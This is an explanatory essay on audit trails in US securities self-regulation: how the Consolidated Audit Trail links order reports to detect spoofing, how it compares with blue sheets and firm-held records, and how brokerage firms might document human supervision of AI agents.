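# Audit trails in self-regulation: from stock order reporting to AI agent logs

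## Why self-regulators depend on mandated records

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its own members. In the US securities business, the SROs include the stock and options exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an association of brokerage firms. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees them all. SROs rely for much of their policing on audit trails, which are time-ordered records of events that let someone else reconstruct later what happened and who did it. The largest in US markets is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of stock and options orders that the SEC required the SROs to build and now proposes to bring under its direct control, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

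FINRA is a private organization. Member fees fund it, and its board includes both industry and public members, according to its *2025 industry snapshot*. A broker-dealer is a firm that buys and sells securities for customers, for itself or both. FINRA explains that any broker-dealer selling to the US public must belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) reported having more than 3,200 member firms.

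The law requires an SRO to comply with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC's rules and its own rules, and to make its members and their staff comply too, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). FINRA can fine firms and individuals, order them to repay customers, suspend them or bar them from the industry. In 2024 it filed 730 new disciplinary actions, expelled four firms and barred 182 individuals, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

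### What the members know and the regulator does not

A brokerage firm knows, or can easily find out, what its traders did this morning, but FINRA depends on the firm or somebody else to supply that information. FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest firms as often as once a year, so much trading takes place between visits. FINRA also received 11,908 complaints directly from investors in 2024, but customers can only complain about what they notice, and some kinds of misconduct are almost invisible from outside the firm.

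In spoofing, for example, a trader who wants to sell shares at a higher price enters large buy orders that he intends to cancel. Other people see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The trader sells to one of them and cancels the fake orders. The buyer has paid a little too much and has no way of knowing it. Each step also looks normal by itself, since traders cancel honest orders all the time. The offence lies in the whole sequence, in which the same person placed both the fake buy orders and the real sell order.

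The volume of trading makes this worse. FINRA processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, more than twice the figure for 2020. Trading is also scattered across what FINRA counts as 29 registered exchanges, roughly 40 alternative trading systems (trading venues that are not exchanges) and hundreds of broker-dealers that fill customers' orders out of their own holdings. None of these sees the whole market. After the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the SEC concluded that existing records were not good enough to reconstruct fully what had been on offer at each venue, even though it had ample legal power to request information.

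Firms keep many records for their own purposes, such as billing customers and settling trades. But a firm that decides what to record also controls what an investigator can find, and it has an obvious reason to leave out anything embarrassing. Voluntary records also differ in format from firm to firm, and the SEC describes merging mismatched sources as slow and prone to error. A mandate addresses both problems, at least in principle. It also makes a missing or defective record an offence in itself, so the regulator can act without first proving what the gap concealed.

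Mandated records do not remove the original imbalance, because the member usually writes them. The regulator still has to judge whether the firm's record is true. This is easier than establishing what the firm did without a record, because a record can be checked in ways that a memory cannot.

### From event to sanction

Different people and machines carry out the several steps between a trader's keystroke and a fine. For the spoofer above, the steps are as follows.

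1. An event happens: the trader cancels the large buy orders.
2. The firm's order system records the cancellation, with the time, the order and the trader.
3. The firm reports the record to a regulator's database, or keeps it and hands it over on request.
4. Software links the record to others: to the original buy orders, and to the sale that the same trader made a moment before.
5. Regulators or the firm's own compliance staff search the linked records for suspicious sequences. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* uses the word "patterns" for the automated searches that do this across markets.
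6. Investigators look into what the search turned up. They may read messages and question the trader, since the order records alone rarely settle what somebody intended.
7. The regulator punishes the people responsible, or the firm and the regulator learn from the case and change a control, or both.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain is less reliable than any single step. Suppose each of the six steps after the event works 90 percent of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that a given piece of misconduct leads to a sanction or a lesson is then 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. The 90 percent figure is invented, but because the probabilities multiply, a very good search tool cannot make up for a bad record.

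A similar failure occurred at BofA Securities, the broker-dealer arm of Bank of America. In 2023 FINRA fined the firm $24 million over 717 instances of spoofing by two former traders in the market for US Treasury securities (government debt) between October 2014 and February 2021. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The failure was in the firm's own surveillance, which had the same steps as FINRA's audit trail. Until November 2015 the firm had no system for detecting spoofing in Treasuries. The system it then installed failed at the search step until mid-2019, because it looked for spoofing by trading algorithms and these two traders placed their orders manually. Until at least December 2020, the surveillance also missed orders that traders entered into certain systems belonging to outside venues, so some events never entered the chain. The linkage step was missing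 until September 2022, because the firm did not look for spoofing across related products, where the fake order is in a Treasury security and the real trade is in a futures contract on it.

Any one of these gaps was enough to hide a trade. Even if the firm had fixed its search for manual spoofing in 2015, it would still have missed a fake order typed into an outside venue's system. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reports that FINRA found almost 280 more instances of trading with some signs of spoofing, none of which the firm's system had flagged.

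That later discovery also suggests that mistakes are easier to correct at some steps than at others. A search that misses something can be run again years later with a better pattern, as long as the records survive somewhere, but no search can recover an event that nobody recorded. So a regulator designing a system from scratch has good reason to worry most about the early steps, where mistakes are permanent.

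### Conduct, supervision and the record-keeping itself

The cancelled order in the example leaves a record of conduct, which shows what a person or machine did and when. People mostly mean this kind of record when they talk about audit trails. Regulators also require records of supervision, which show that someone in charge reviewed that conduct, for instance that a manager checked a trader's cancellations for the week and queried two of them.

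FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every member firm to maintain a system for supervising the people associated with it, "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's rules. Final responsibility for supervision stays with the firm. The firm's procedures must require a registered principal (a manager registered with FINRA to supervise) to review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing.

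A principal does not have to study every trade, because the rule lets a firm concentrate on the areas where violations are most likely, as long as its method for choosing them is reasonable. The rule is stricter about independence. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities or report to the people they supervise, though a firm too small to manage this can document why and explain what it does instead. This restriction matters in practice, since one of the two BofA traders was a supervisor.

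For emails and other communications, the rule requires evidence of a review to show who the reviewer was, what he or she reviewed, the date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. It also states, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." An email system can automatically log that somebody opened a message but not whether that person read it carefully, and FINRA evidently did not want firms to offer such a log as proof of careful reading.

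Self-regulators also need records of how firms keep their records, including how they synchronize their clocks. If one firm's clock runs two seconds fast, an investigator who combines its records with another firm's may see a cancellation that seems to come after the trade it preceded, and the case can depend on that order. FINRA therefore requires firms to log each time they synchronize the clocks they use for time stamps, along with the results and any drift beyond the permitted tolerance, and to keep five years of these logs. Under FINRA's *6865. Time Stamp and Clock Synchronization Rule Violations* (2017), a firm that makes a practice of reporting events with time stamps from unsynchronized clocks may be in violation for that alone, unless it has a reasonable justification. A log of corrections also helps outsiders check a record, because it shows them what the record looked like before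 somebody changed it.

Some of these records are much easier for an outsider to test than others. An order sent from a broker to an exchange leaves a record at both, so comparing the two can expose a broker who invents or deletes an order. To fake a trade, the broker would also need a matching record in another firm's computers. A clock can be checked against a more accurate clock. A review is harder to verify because it takes place largely in the reviewer's head, and often the only trace is an entry that the reviewer made and could have faked with a click.

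### AI agents and the people who supervise them

Until recently, the conduct under review came from people, or from trading programs that followed rules someone had written. FINRA's *GenAI* defines AI agents, by contrast, as systems that can autonomously carry out tasks for a user, planning, deciding and acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". Suppose an office manager tells an agent to reorder printer toner for less than $200. The agent looks up the printer model, compares sellers, fills a basket, asks the manager to approve the payment and places the order. The agent log records the instruction, the pages the agent read, each action and its result, and the manager's decision to approve. The payment entry is a record of conduct, and the approval entry is a record of supervision. If someone later checked that nobody had altered the log, the result of that check would be a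 record of the record-keeping.

In the January 2026 post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, the FINRA executive in charge of regulatory operations, lists the kinds of AI agents that member brokerage firms have begun to explore. Some write and test software, some execute trades, and some monitor trading for manipulation, so an agent may be part of a firm's supervisory system as well as subject to it. Ruppert notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may also lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. An agent may carry out a bizarre instruction that a new broker would probably ask somebody about.

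Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told the regulator they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, though that figure covers chatbots and summarizing tools as well as agents. FINRA holds that its rules are technology-neutral, so firms must still supervise work done by software. How that duty applies to agents is less obvious, because Rule 3110 covers the supervision of "associated persons", and an agent is not a person. Presumably the duty reaches the agent through the transactions and messages it produces, and through the staff of the deployer, the firm that uses the agent and is responsible for its use.

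A human reviewer can supervise an agent in a few ways, and most deployers will mix them. The reviewer can approve each action before it takes effect, as the office manager did with the payment. Brokerage already has versions of this. Almazora says the practices FINRA highlighted for selling private credit include having a principal approve every customer's subscription in advance. Prior approval can stop harm before it happens, but it limits the agent to the reviewer's speed. If the agent proposes several hundred actions an hour, the reviewer has a few seconds for each, and the log will fill up with approvals whether or not the reviewer thought about them.

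Setting limits in advance avoids that bottleneck, though limits only cover problems that somebody foresaw. The office manager's $200 ceiling is one such limit. Almazora reports that FINRA's suggestions for agents include narrow access to the firm's systems and no access to those for trading, payments or changes to customer accounts. A person makes these decisions before the agent starts, so the relevant record shows who chose the limits, when they chose them, and which of the agent's attempted actions were blocked.

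A reviewer can also watch the agent as it works, with the power to stop it. FINRA's suggestions include clear authority to shut an agent down. Live monitoring suits tasks where trouble builds up gradually and a person can recognize it in time. However, it is hard to document, because when nothing goes wrong, the log can be the same whether the reviewer was attentive or absent.

The reviewer can also check a sample of the agent's actions afterwards, much as a principal does under Rule 3110 when the firm selects its riskiest trades for review. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing a model's prompts and outputs, tracking which version they used and when, and checking regularly for errors. Sampling handles large volumes best, and it can leave a decent record if the reviewer notes how they drew the sample and what was wrong with it. But the agent has already acted by then, and some actions,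 such as a payment to a fraudster, are hard to undo.

All four approaches draw on records of what the agent did. Software can produce these in large quantities, although FINRA warns that an agent's long chains of reasoning may be difficult to trace. Evidence of what the human supervisor did is much more limited. It may be an approval, a setting, a name on a shift rota, or a note that someone checked forty items and found them in order. A deployer under pressure can produce all of these without supervising anything. Can records of human supervision be made trustworthy enough for a self-regulatory body to act on them?

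## How order events are linked and searched for misconduct

A regulator looking for spoofing needs the whole sequence of orders and cancellations, but usually no single firm has all of it. The CAT combines these records in a central database, to which the exchanges and their member broker-dealers must report. FINRA CAT, LLC, a subsidiary of FINRA, runs the database for the SROs, which built the CAT under an agreement called the CAT NMS (national market system) Plan. The plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), a manual of several hundred pages, contains the reporting instructions.

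### What firms report, and when

The CAT follows each order in a stock or listed option from the moment a firm receives or originates it until the shares reach an account. Each kind of step has its own type of report. The main ones are:

- **New order:** a firm receives an order from a customer or starts one for itself.
- **Order route:** a firm sends the order to another firm or to an exchange.
- **Order accepted:** the recipient takes the order.
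- **Order modified** and **order cancelled:** somebody changes the terms or withdraws what is left.
- **Trade:** the order executes, in whole or in part.
- **Allocation:** a firm places the executed shares in a particular account.

There are further types for quotes, for orders that move between desks inside one firm, and for options orders that combine several contracts.

Nearly every report contains the security's symbol, a time stamp, a code for the reporting firm and the firm's own identifier for the order. Depending on the event, it also gives the price, the quantity, whether the order is to buy or sell, and any special instructions. A new-order report adds a code for the account behind the order. Firms report from their own perspective, so a broker lists a customer's instructions as it received them and then, in the route report, as it sent them on. The two reports will differ if the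 broker changed the terms in between.

Rule 613 requires reports by 8:00 a.m. Eastern Time on the trading day after an order event. The CAT's software checks the reports and returns any errors, and firms have until 8:00 a.m. on the third trading day after the event to send corrections. The CAT can therefore be used to reconstruct what happened, but it is too slow to stop manipulation while it is happening.

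### Time stamps and clocks

Firms must timestamp electronic events to the millisecond, or more finely if their systems already do so. Manual events, which include orders that arrive by telephone, email or instant message, need a time only to the nearest second. If somebody later enters the order into an electronic system, the firm must also report the time of entry to the millisecond.

A firm's clocks may drift by up to 50 milliseconds, according to FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, and FINRA's rules allow one second for clocks used only for manual events or allocations. The SEC's proposal of November 2026 would keep both limits, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years, compared with the five that FINRA requires now. Newsroom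 America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the proposal would abolish the rule that created the CAT. But firms would still report substantially the same data, directly to the SEC or its designee, so most of the system described here would probably remain.

A compliant firm's clock can run up to 50 milliseconds fast or slow, so two firms' clocks can differ by 100 milliseconds. If Broker A's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, Broker B's is 50 milliseconds slow, and B cancels an order 90 milliseconds after A sends it, the records will show the cancellation 10 milliseconds before the order. Trading programs can place and cancel many orders in that time, so sorting every firm's reports by time would put some events in the wrong order.

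### The daisy chain

The CAT avoids this problem because its software joins events by matching identifiers instead of using time. The plan's term for this is a "daisy chain approach".

1. Each firm that handles an order gives it an order ID of its own and puts that ID in all its reports about the order. The software joins reports that have the same firm, date, symbol and order ID.
2. A firm that sends the order on attaches another identifier, the routed order ID, to the electronic message. It also puts this ID in its route report.
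3. The receiving firm gives the order a new order ID from its own system. Its acceptance report contains this new ID and the routed order ID that came with the message.
4. The software compares route reports with acceptance reports. For two brokers, it joins a pair if the sender, the receiver, the date, the symbol and the routed order ID all match. For a route to an exchange, the name of the electronic connection must match as well.
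5. When no more reports can be joined, the software gives the whole chain a single CAT-Order-ID.

The reports form a graph, with a line between any two that share a key. An order's history is a connected component of this graph, meaning all the reports that are linked to one another, directly or through other reports. The customer's broker and the exchange don't need to share an identifier, or even know of each other, as long as every firm between them reports both of its connections.

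This design lets firms keep the order IDs they already use instead of adopting a common numbering system, but both parties to a route must report exactly the same values in the shared key. A broker may have several codes assigned by different SROs, and both parties have to report the same one. Some exchanges' systems strip out spaces or special characters, so the routed order ID an exchange records can differ from the one the broker sent. The CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026) therefore specifies what brokers should put in each field for each exchange.

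The shared key must also be unique. If Broker A sends Broker B two orders in the same stock on the same day with the same routed order ID, the software returns all the reports with that key as unlinked.

### An order for 1,000 shares

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares of XYZ at no more than $20 each. Broker A sends the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange fills 400 shares, and a minute later the customer cancels the rest. The identifiers and times below are invented, but the sequence follows the manual.

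| No. | Time | Reporter | Event | Reporter's order ID | Routed order ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | New order, 1,000 shares | A17 | |
| 2 | 10:00:00.040 | Broker A | Order route to Broker B | A17 | R_501 |
| 3 | 10:00:00.045 | Broker B | Order accepted | B88 | R_501 |
| 4 | 10:00:00.060 | Broker B | Order route to exchange | B88 | R_902 |
| 5 | 10:00:00.061 | Exchange | Order accepted | X3 | R_902 |
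| 6 | 10:00:07.300 | Exchange | Trade, 400 shares | X3 | |
| 7 | 10:01:00.000 | Broker A | Route cancelled | A17 | R_501 |
| 8 | 10:01:00.006 | Broker B | Route cancelled | B88 | R_902 |
| 9 | 10:01:00.008 | Exchange | Order cancelled, 600 shares | X3 | |
| 10 | 10:01:00.010 | Broker B | Order cancelled, 600 shares | B88 | |
| 11 | 10:01:00.015 | Broker A | Order cancelled, 600 shares | A17 | |

Broker A's four reports share A17, Broker B's four share B88, and the exchange's three share X3. R_501 joins A17 to B88, and R_902 joins B88 to X3. All eleven reports therefore get the same CAT-Order-ID, and a regulator who starts with the trade in line 6 can follow it back to the customer's account in line 1.

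The cancellation takes five lines because each firm reports its own part in it. Broker A must also report when the customer asked to cancel, either separately or, as the table assumes, with an extra time stamp in line 11. An investigator of spoofing needs to know whether the customer or one of the brokers withdrew the order, and the records differ in each case. If Broker A had withdrawn the order from Broker B on its own initiative and kept the customer's order open, it would have reported a cancelled route but no customer request. If Broker B had cancelled without being asked, it would have reported the cancellation, and Broker A would not have had to report a cancelled route.

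If Broker B's software drops the underscore, line 3 gives the routed order ID as R501, and the eleven reports fall into two groups. Lines 1, 2, 7 and 11 show a customer's order that went to Broker B and ended with a cancellation. The other seven lines show an order from Broker A that bought 400 shares for no identifiable customer. The CAT NMS Plan uses nearly the same mistake as an example in its guidance to firms, where a receiver that turns AB_0001 into AB001 breaks the audit trail and leaves the route unlinked.

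A search for everything this customer bought would now miss the purchase. The regulator could still tell that something was missing, because Broker A reported cancelling only 600 of the 1,000 shares, but the linked record would not show where, when, or at what price the other 400 traded. An investigator might try to repair the chain by hand, since line 3 still names Broker A as the sender. But Broker A may have sent Broker B hundreds of orders in XYZ that morning. If several were for 1,000 shares and were sent within 100 milliseconds of each other, the investigator could not tell them apart by their time stamps.

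The software can at least detect the break, because line 2 calls for a matching report that it cannot find. This check is possible because sender and receiver both report the order. Such two-sided reporting is expensive, and the SEC has asked whether to keep it. The FIA Principal Traders Group, an association of firms that trade with their own money, wants the SEC to end what it calls duplicative reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges. Line 4 does repeat much of line 5, since the exchange already knows what it received. But lines 4 and 8, Broker B's reports of what it sent to the exchange, are the only places where Broker B's order ID appears next to R_902. Without them, the exchange's reports could not be linked to the customer unless the exchange also reported Broker B's order ID.

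### Searching for spoofing and layering

Once the chains are in place, a regulator can search them for the sequence of events that reveals spoofing. Suppose a trader owns 500 shares of XYZ, and other people are bidding $20.00 for the stock. He offers his shares at $20.03 through one broker and uses another to enter orders to buy 2,000 shares at each of three prices: $19.99, $19.98 and $19.97. Other traders raise their bids, and one of them pays $20.03 for his 500 shares. A fifth of a second later, he cancels his buy orders. Regulators call this kind of spoofing layering, because the fake orders form layers at several prices.

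A simple search for this, with invented thresholds, might run as follows.

1. Collect all of one customer's orders in XYZ, across every broker.
2. For each sale, list the customer's buy orders that were open at that moment.
3. Keep the cases where the buy orders were at least five times the size of the sale and the customer cancelled them, unfilled, within a second of it.
4. Count how often this happened, and compare it with how often the same customer cancels buy orders when there has been no sale.

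The trader above passes step 3, since his buy orders were twelve times the size of his sale. One such case is weak evidence of misconduct. An honest market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, may also sell 500 shares and then withdraw its bids because the price has moved. Step 4 helps to tell the two apart. A trader who cancels 95 percent of his large buy orders just after a sale, but few of them at other times, is more suspicious than one who cancels constantly.

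The regulator needs the linked data for every step. The exchange's reports identify the broker that sent the order, not the customer, so the regulator could not group orders by customer in step 1 without the links. Linking also prevents double counting. The 1,000-share order in the table appears as an order at three different firms, and a search that treated these as separate orders would count 3,000 shares of demand. In step 3, the search has to allow some extra time on either side of the sale, because differences between the firms' clocks may make it unclear whether the cancellation came before or after it.

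Traders can also evade any fixed threshold. A spoofer who waits two seconds before cancelling escapes the search above. Regulators can widen the window, but the search then flags more honest traders, and investigators have to spend time ruling them out.

This search would not work on a record of executed trades at any threshold. The record would show only a sale of 500 shares at $20.03, as it would for an honest sale, because the 6,000 fake shares never traded. Regulators worked with records of this kind for decades. They sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, and an electronic version of these "blue sheets" is still in use. The SEC notes that blue sheets cover only executed trades, with no routes, modifications or cancellations, and that regulators use CAT data to investigate layering and spoofing. One remaining advantage of blue sheets is that they contain customers' names, which the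 CAT no longer does.

### Volume and results

These searches run over a very large body of data. The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 anticipated more than 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The actual totals, according to the SEC, were 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The last figure is more than ten times the forecast and comes to about 611 billion per trading day. (FINRA's own daily figure for 2024 is higher, presumably because it includes data from other sources.)

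Options account for some of the growth. A single stock can have hundreds of options, and a small change in its price can lead market makers to revise their quotes on many of them. SEC staff calculated that the median number of options quotes per day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

At this scale, a search that wrongly flagged one event in a billion would still produce about 600 false alarms to review every trading day. Linking so many events is also expensive. In September 2025 the SEC allowed the SROs to relax the deadlines for creating linked histories and the requirements for reprocessing late records. That saves money, but regulators may have to wait longer for a complete chain, and some late reports may never be added to one.

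The SEC's account of how regulators use the CAT shows that it helps them investigate conduct that blue sheets would miss. It is much harder to establish whether the CAT deters misconduct. Even many successful cases would not settle this, because the number of cases depends on both how much spoofing there is and how much of it regulators detect. A rise in cases after a new database opens could mean that detection has improved or that spoofing has become more common, while a fall could mean that traders were deterred or that they found methods the searches miss.

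A better test would compare similar markets with and without the CAT. Broker-dealers joined in five phases, and the SROs reported that the system was complete in July 2024, so a researcher might compare trading before and after each phase. But measuring spoofing requires records of cancelled orders, which were less complete before the CAT, so an apparent change in spoofing could easily be a change in data quality.

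### What the order data leaves out

The CAT covers only stocks and listed options, so the Treasury orders in the BofA Securities case would not appear in it. Futures orders would not appear either. If a spoofer places fake orders in futures and makes the real trade in a stock, the CAT records only the real trade. The chain of linked records also stops when a broker sends an order to a foreign firm that does not report to the CAT. In January 2026 the SEC indefinitely exempted from CAT reporting electronic responses to requests for quotes if the responder must take a further step before a trade can happen.

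Other events in the database are not firmly linked to a chain. Brokers do not have to supply a routed order ID for manual routes, so an order that one broker telephones to another may have no key to match. Allocation reports show which account received shares but need not link to particular orders or trades, so an investigator may have to work out which order the shares came from.

Even a complete chain records only what a trader did, such as when they entered and cancelled an order. It has no field for the reason. An honest market maker and a spoofer can produce identical reports for a single cancellation, even though their intentions differed when they placed the order. A long series of suspicious cancellations is good but circumstantial evidence of intent, and the CAT does not contain the messages or testimony that might confirm it. If a customer sends an order by instant message, the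 broker reports the order's time and terms but not the rest of the conversation.

The CAT has no event for supervision. A report can flag an event as manual, but the flag only describes how someone communicated or executed the order, not whether anyone reviewed it. If an AI agent placed an order, the linked reports would show where the order went and what happened to it, but not whether anyone had approved it or was watching.

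Order data can still be evidence of poor supervision. If a trader repeats the same suspicious sequence of orders hundreds of times over several years, probably nobody was reviewing the trades properly. But a year without suspicious sequences is only weak evidence of good supervision, because the firm's traders may have followed the rules even though nobody was checking.

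## Who holds the records: firms, regulators or a central database

Brokerage firms keep the evidence of supervision that the CAT lacks, along with emails, account documents and other records. Regulators can leave such records with the firms and demand them when needed. They can also send every firm a standard question, have one SRO collect reports from its own members, or put everyone's reports in a central repository. US regulators have tried all four, roughly in that order, and still use every one except the single-SRO database.

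### Records that stay at the firm

Two SEC rules govern firm-retained records, which a broker-dealer keeps itself and hands over on request. Rule 17a-3, reprinted with official interpretations in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations* (2026), requires a "blotter", an itemized daily list of all purchases, sales and movements of cash or securities. It also requires a memorandum of every order, including orders that are never executed. The memorandum must show the order's terms, any change or cancellation, the account, when the firm received the order and sent it on, and which employee was responsible for the account. If someone else took or entered the order, the firm must be able to identify that person too.

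eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (Rule 17a-4) requires firms to keep blotters for six years and order memoranda for three. Firms must also keep business communications, including internal messages, and any approvals of them for three years. They must keep each supervisory manual until three years after they stop using it. An examiner checking whether a manager was really supervising would start with these approvals and manuals. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing their AI agents' prompts and outputs, which would make those logs firm-held records too.

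Until recently, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, described in its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). A firm may now use a system that allows changes if the system keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, records who made each one where applicable, and can re-create the original. Suppose a clerk changes the time on an order from 10:02 to 9:58. Unalterable storage keeps the 10:02 record and adds the correction as a new one. Under the alternative, the screen may show only 9:58, but the system must still be able to produce the 10:02 version and show when it changed. The SEC expected that many firms could then use their ordinary business systems instead of maintaining a separate archive.

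The same amendments let a senior executive of the firm promise to help regulators get its records. Previously, an outside company had to make that promise and be able to download the records itself. Using an executive is cheaper, but it removes an outsider who could have produced the records if the firm's managers refused.

FINRA obtains these records under its Rule 8210, which lets its staff demand information, take testimony under oath, and inspect and copy a member's books. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas as a government agency can, so it relies on the threat of exclusion. Its *Compliance With Information and Testimony Requests* (2025) warns that it may expel a firm, or bar a person from the industry, for refusing to answer or for answering untruthfully or incompletely. The rule also covers records held by a service provider if the member controls them or has a right to demand them. Presumably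 this would include an AI vendor's logs if the brokerage firm had a contractual right to see them.

### Messages that never reached the archive

Both storage options protect a record only once the firm has stored it. The SEC's cases about off-channel messaging, meaning business conducted on apps or accounts the firm does not record, show how much can go missing before then. The SEC found "pervasive and longstanding" use of channels such as iMessage and WhatsApp at 11 firms, going back to at least 2019, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges Wells, BNP, Others With Electronic Communications Misuse*. Another 26 firms settled in August 2024, with penalties ranging from $400,000 to $50 million, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC enforcement sweep regarding off-channel communications net 26 more settlements*. Twelve more settled in January 2025 and admitted the facts, according to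 White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*.

The SEC counts 95 such actions since its 2022 fiscal year, with $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million each. Under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, it no longer regards them as a success and has called them a "misallocation of Commission resources", according to Orrick (2026). In a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC says the cases identified no direct harm to investors from the violations.

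That is a reasonable criticism of how the SEC spent its time, but it is weak evidence that the missing messages were harmless, because the messages that might have revealed harm are the missing ones. Some of the chats may have concealed misconduct, and many were probably routine. The fines do not show how often a lost message spoiled an investigation.

The cases show that an archive can satisfy every technical requirement and still be badly incomplete. If a trader discusses an order on WhatsApp, the firm's archive looks as if the conversation never happened. To find the missing messages, a regulator needs the other person's copy, the trader's phone or a confession. This may be why the SEC gave significantly lower penalties to three of the 26 firms in return for reporting themselves.

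Demanding the messages from the individual does not always work either. Fallah (2026), in *$1.1 million FINRA fine for AML compliance failings*, describes a former securities representative who refused to tell FINRA whether he had used unapproved channels with customers. FINRA barred him from the industry for refusing, but this did not produce the messages.

### Blue sheets

Blue sheets, which became electronic in the late 1980s, spare regulators from interpreting each firm's own record format. A regulator asks brokers for every trade that they or their customers made in a particular security over a set period. Firms normally have ten business days to reply. The reply lists the date, price and quantity of each trade, along with each customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. This suits an investigation into who bought shares just before a takeover announcement, where the names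 matter more than the exact sequence of orders.

Blue sheets are worse at reconstructing a sequence of events. They leave out orders that never traded, and they had no field for the time of a trade until the SEC added one under a rule about large traders. They are also slow when an order passes through several firms. In the earlier example, a customer's order went from Broker A to Broker B and then to an exchange. A regulator who started at the exchange would ask Broker B, wait up to ten business days to learn that the order came from Broker A, and then wait up to ten more for the customer's name, for a total of up to four weeks. Asking every broker at once would be faster, but the regulator would then receive personal data about many people who had done nothing suspicious.

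Those replies are also a security risk. The SEC quotes a warning from the Financial Information Forum, a group of brokers, exchanges and technology companies, that one reply could contain "tens or hundreds of thousands" of unencrypted Social Security numbers. The Forum knew of no controls requiring regulators to encrypt them in storage. Keeping data at the firms until regulators request it reduces how much regulators hold, but it doesn't secure the copies they receive.

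Regulators still use blue sheets partly because they cover bonds as well as stocks and can go back further than CAT data. The SROs may delete CAT data after five years, while brokers must keep some of the records behind blue sheets for six.

### Audit trails built under government orders

The first large standing record of orders came out of an SEC enforcement case against a self-regulator. In August 1996 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), now FINRA, settled the case by accepting an SEC order to build an audit trail for stocks listed on Nasdaq. It built the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), and its members reported their orders to it. In 2000 a group of options exchanges accepted a similar settlement, which led to the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System.

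NASD had the power to make rules for its members, so it could presumably have proposed such a system without being sued. It may have had little reason to hurry because its members would have borne much of the cost and were the people most likely to be caught, but this is a guess about its motives, and two settlements are a small sample. Individual exchanges also had audit trails for their own markets, and the SEC does not suggest that it had to force the exchanges to build them. But all the large trails that combined many firms' orders came from the two settlements or the later rule that created the CAT, and in each case the government required self-regulators to build them.

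NASD and later FINRA extended OATS to stocks traded off the exchanges, and then to all exchange-listed stocks. FINRA supplemented OATS with data from exchanges that had hired FINRA to help with regulation. But OATS still did not include options, and investigators had to merge it with other records to see the whole market.

The SEC proposed Rule 613, which required the SROs to build the CAT together, on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the Flash Crash. Regulators had struggled to reconstruct the crash, but the SEC had probably been working on such a complicated proposal for some time, so the crash may have only made it more urgent. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the SROs' plan in November 2016. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, once it was satisfied with the quality of its members' CAT reports. The SROs reported in July 2024 that the CAT was complete, 14 years after the proposal.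 The SEC acknowledges that it never expected completion to take eight years from approval.

### How the arrangements compare

| | Firm-retained records | Blue sheets | OATS | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | On demand, one firm at a time | Ten business days | Already at FINRA | Next trading day, with links later |
| **Coverage** | Widest, including messages and reviews | Executed trades, with names | FINRA members' stock orders | Stock and listed options orders across the market, without names |
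| **Cost** | Storage at every firm | Work for each request | Routine reporting by members | Routine reporting, plus a database budgeted at about $156 million for 2026 |
| **What a thief could take** | One firm's records, including customers' identities | Whatever the replies contain, including Social Security numbers | Many firms' orders | Years of orders from the whole market, under coded identities |
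| **Member's chance to alter or lose records** | High until the record is in proper storage | The firm prepares its answer after learning of the inquiry | The firm can misreport, but FINRA keeps what it sent | As for OATS, and the recipient's report may expose an error |

The timing of a report matters a lot for the last row. A broker that reports to the CAT by the next morning does not yet know which of its billions of events will interest an investigator. To hide something, it has to falsify the record at once and hope that the other firm's report does not contradict it. A broker that answers a blue-sheet request or a Rule 8210 demand already knows that FINRA is interested in a certain stock or employee, so it can deliberately lose a file or read the question narrowly. The penalties for doing so are severe, but FINRA can impose them only if it notices.

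A central repository therefore reduces the opportunity to tamper with a record later. But it is seriously limited as a record of supervision, because a database of this size needs standard fields. An order's price fits into a standard field more easily than a manager's reasons for approving the order, which are more likely to be in an email at the firm.

### Taking personal data out of the CAT

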